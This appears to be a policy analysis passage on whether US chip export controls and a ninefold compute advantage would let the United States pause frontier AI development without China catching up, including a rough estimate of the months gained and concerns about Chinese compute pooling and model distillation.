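Some people who want to slow AI development in the United States also want tighter chip controls, because they fear that China would otherwise catch up during the slowdown. Much of their concern is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls believe that the United States can pace its own development only if something also slows China. Jensen Huang and others who oppose tighter controls see recursive self-improvement as another step in ordinary progress, which would make a short lead much less valuable.

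Parrack argues that the United States can slow down without falling behind because it has a ninefold advantage in computing power. As AI systems take over more research, a country with more chips can run more AI researchers and experiments at once. It can also put more AI workers into its economy and, if necessary, its armed forces. A country that pauses its most advanced training runs but keeps building datacentres retains this advantage and can speed up again later.

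Amodei's fourfold rate gives a rough idea of how much extra time strict enforcement would buy. Moving from Rhodium's transactional scenario to its strict one in 2027 widens the gap from 7 to 12, which is worth

log (12 ÷ 7) ÷ log 4 ≈ 0.39 years,

or nearly five months. In 2030 it would be worth between four and eleven months, depending on Chinese chip production. The same method overstates the present American lead by about a factor of two, so it may be safer to halve these figures. Two or three extra months in 2027 would be enough for some additional safety testing, but not for a long pause.

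Parrack also considers whether China might pool its computing power when American companies cannot. If the United States had nine times as much computing power as China, but its largest developer held only a fifth of the American total, that developer would have 1.8 times as much as a Chinese developer using all of China's. Beijing might be more willing to requisition chips from its own AI companies if it thought the United States had paused at a decisive moment.

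During a pause, Chinese developers could also keep distilling the best American models while no stronger ones appeared. American developers who wanted to slow down without losing their lead would therefore have to protect their models' outputs from distillation as well as limit China's supply of chips.
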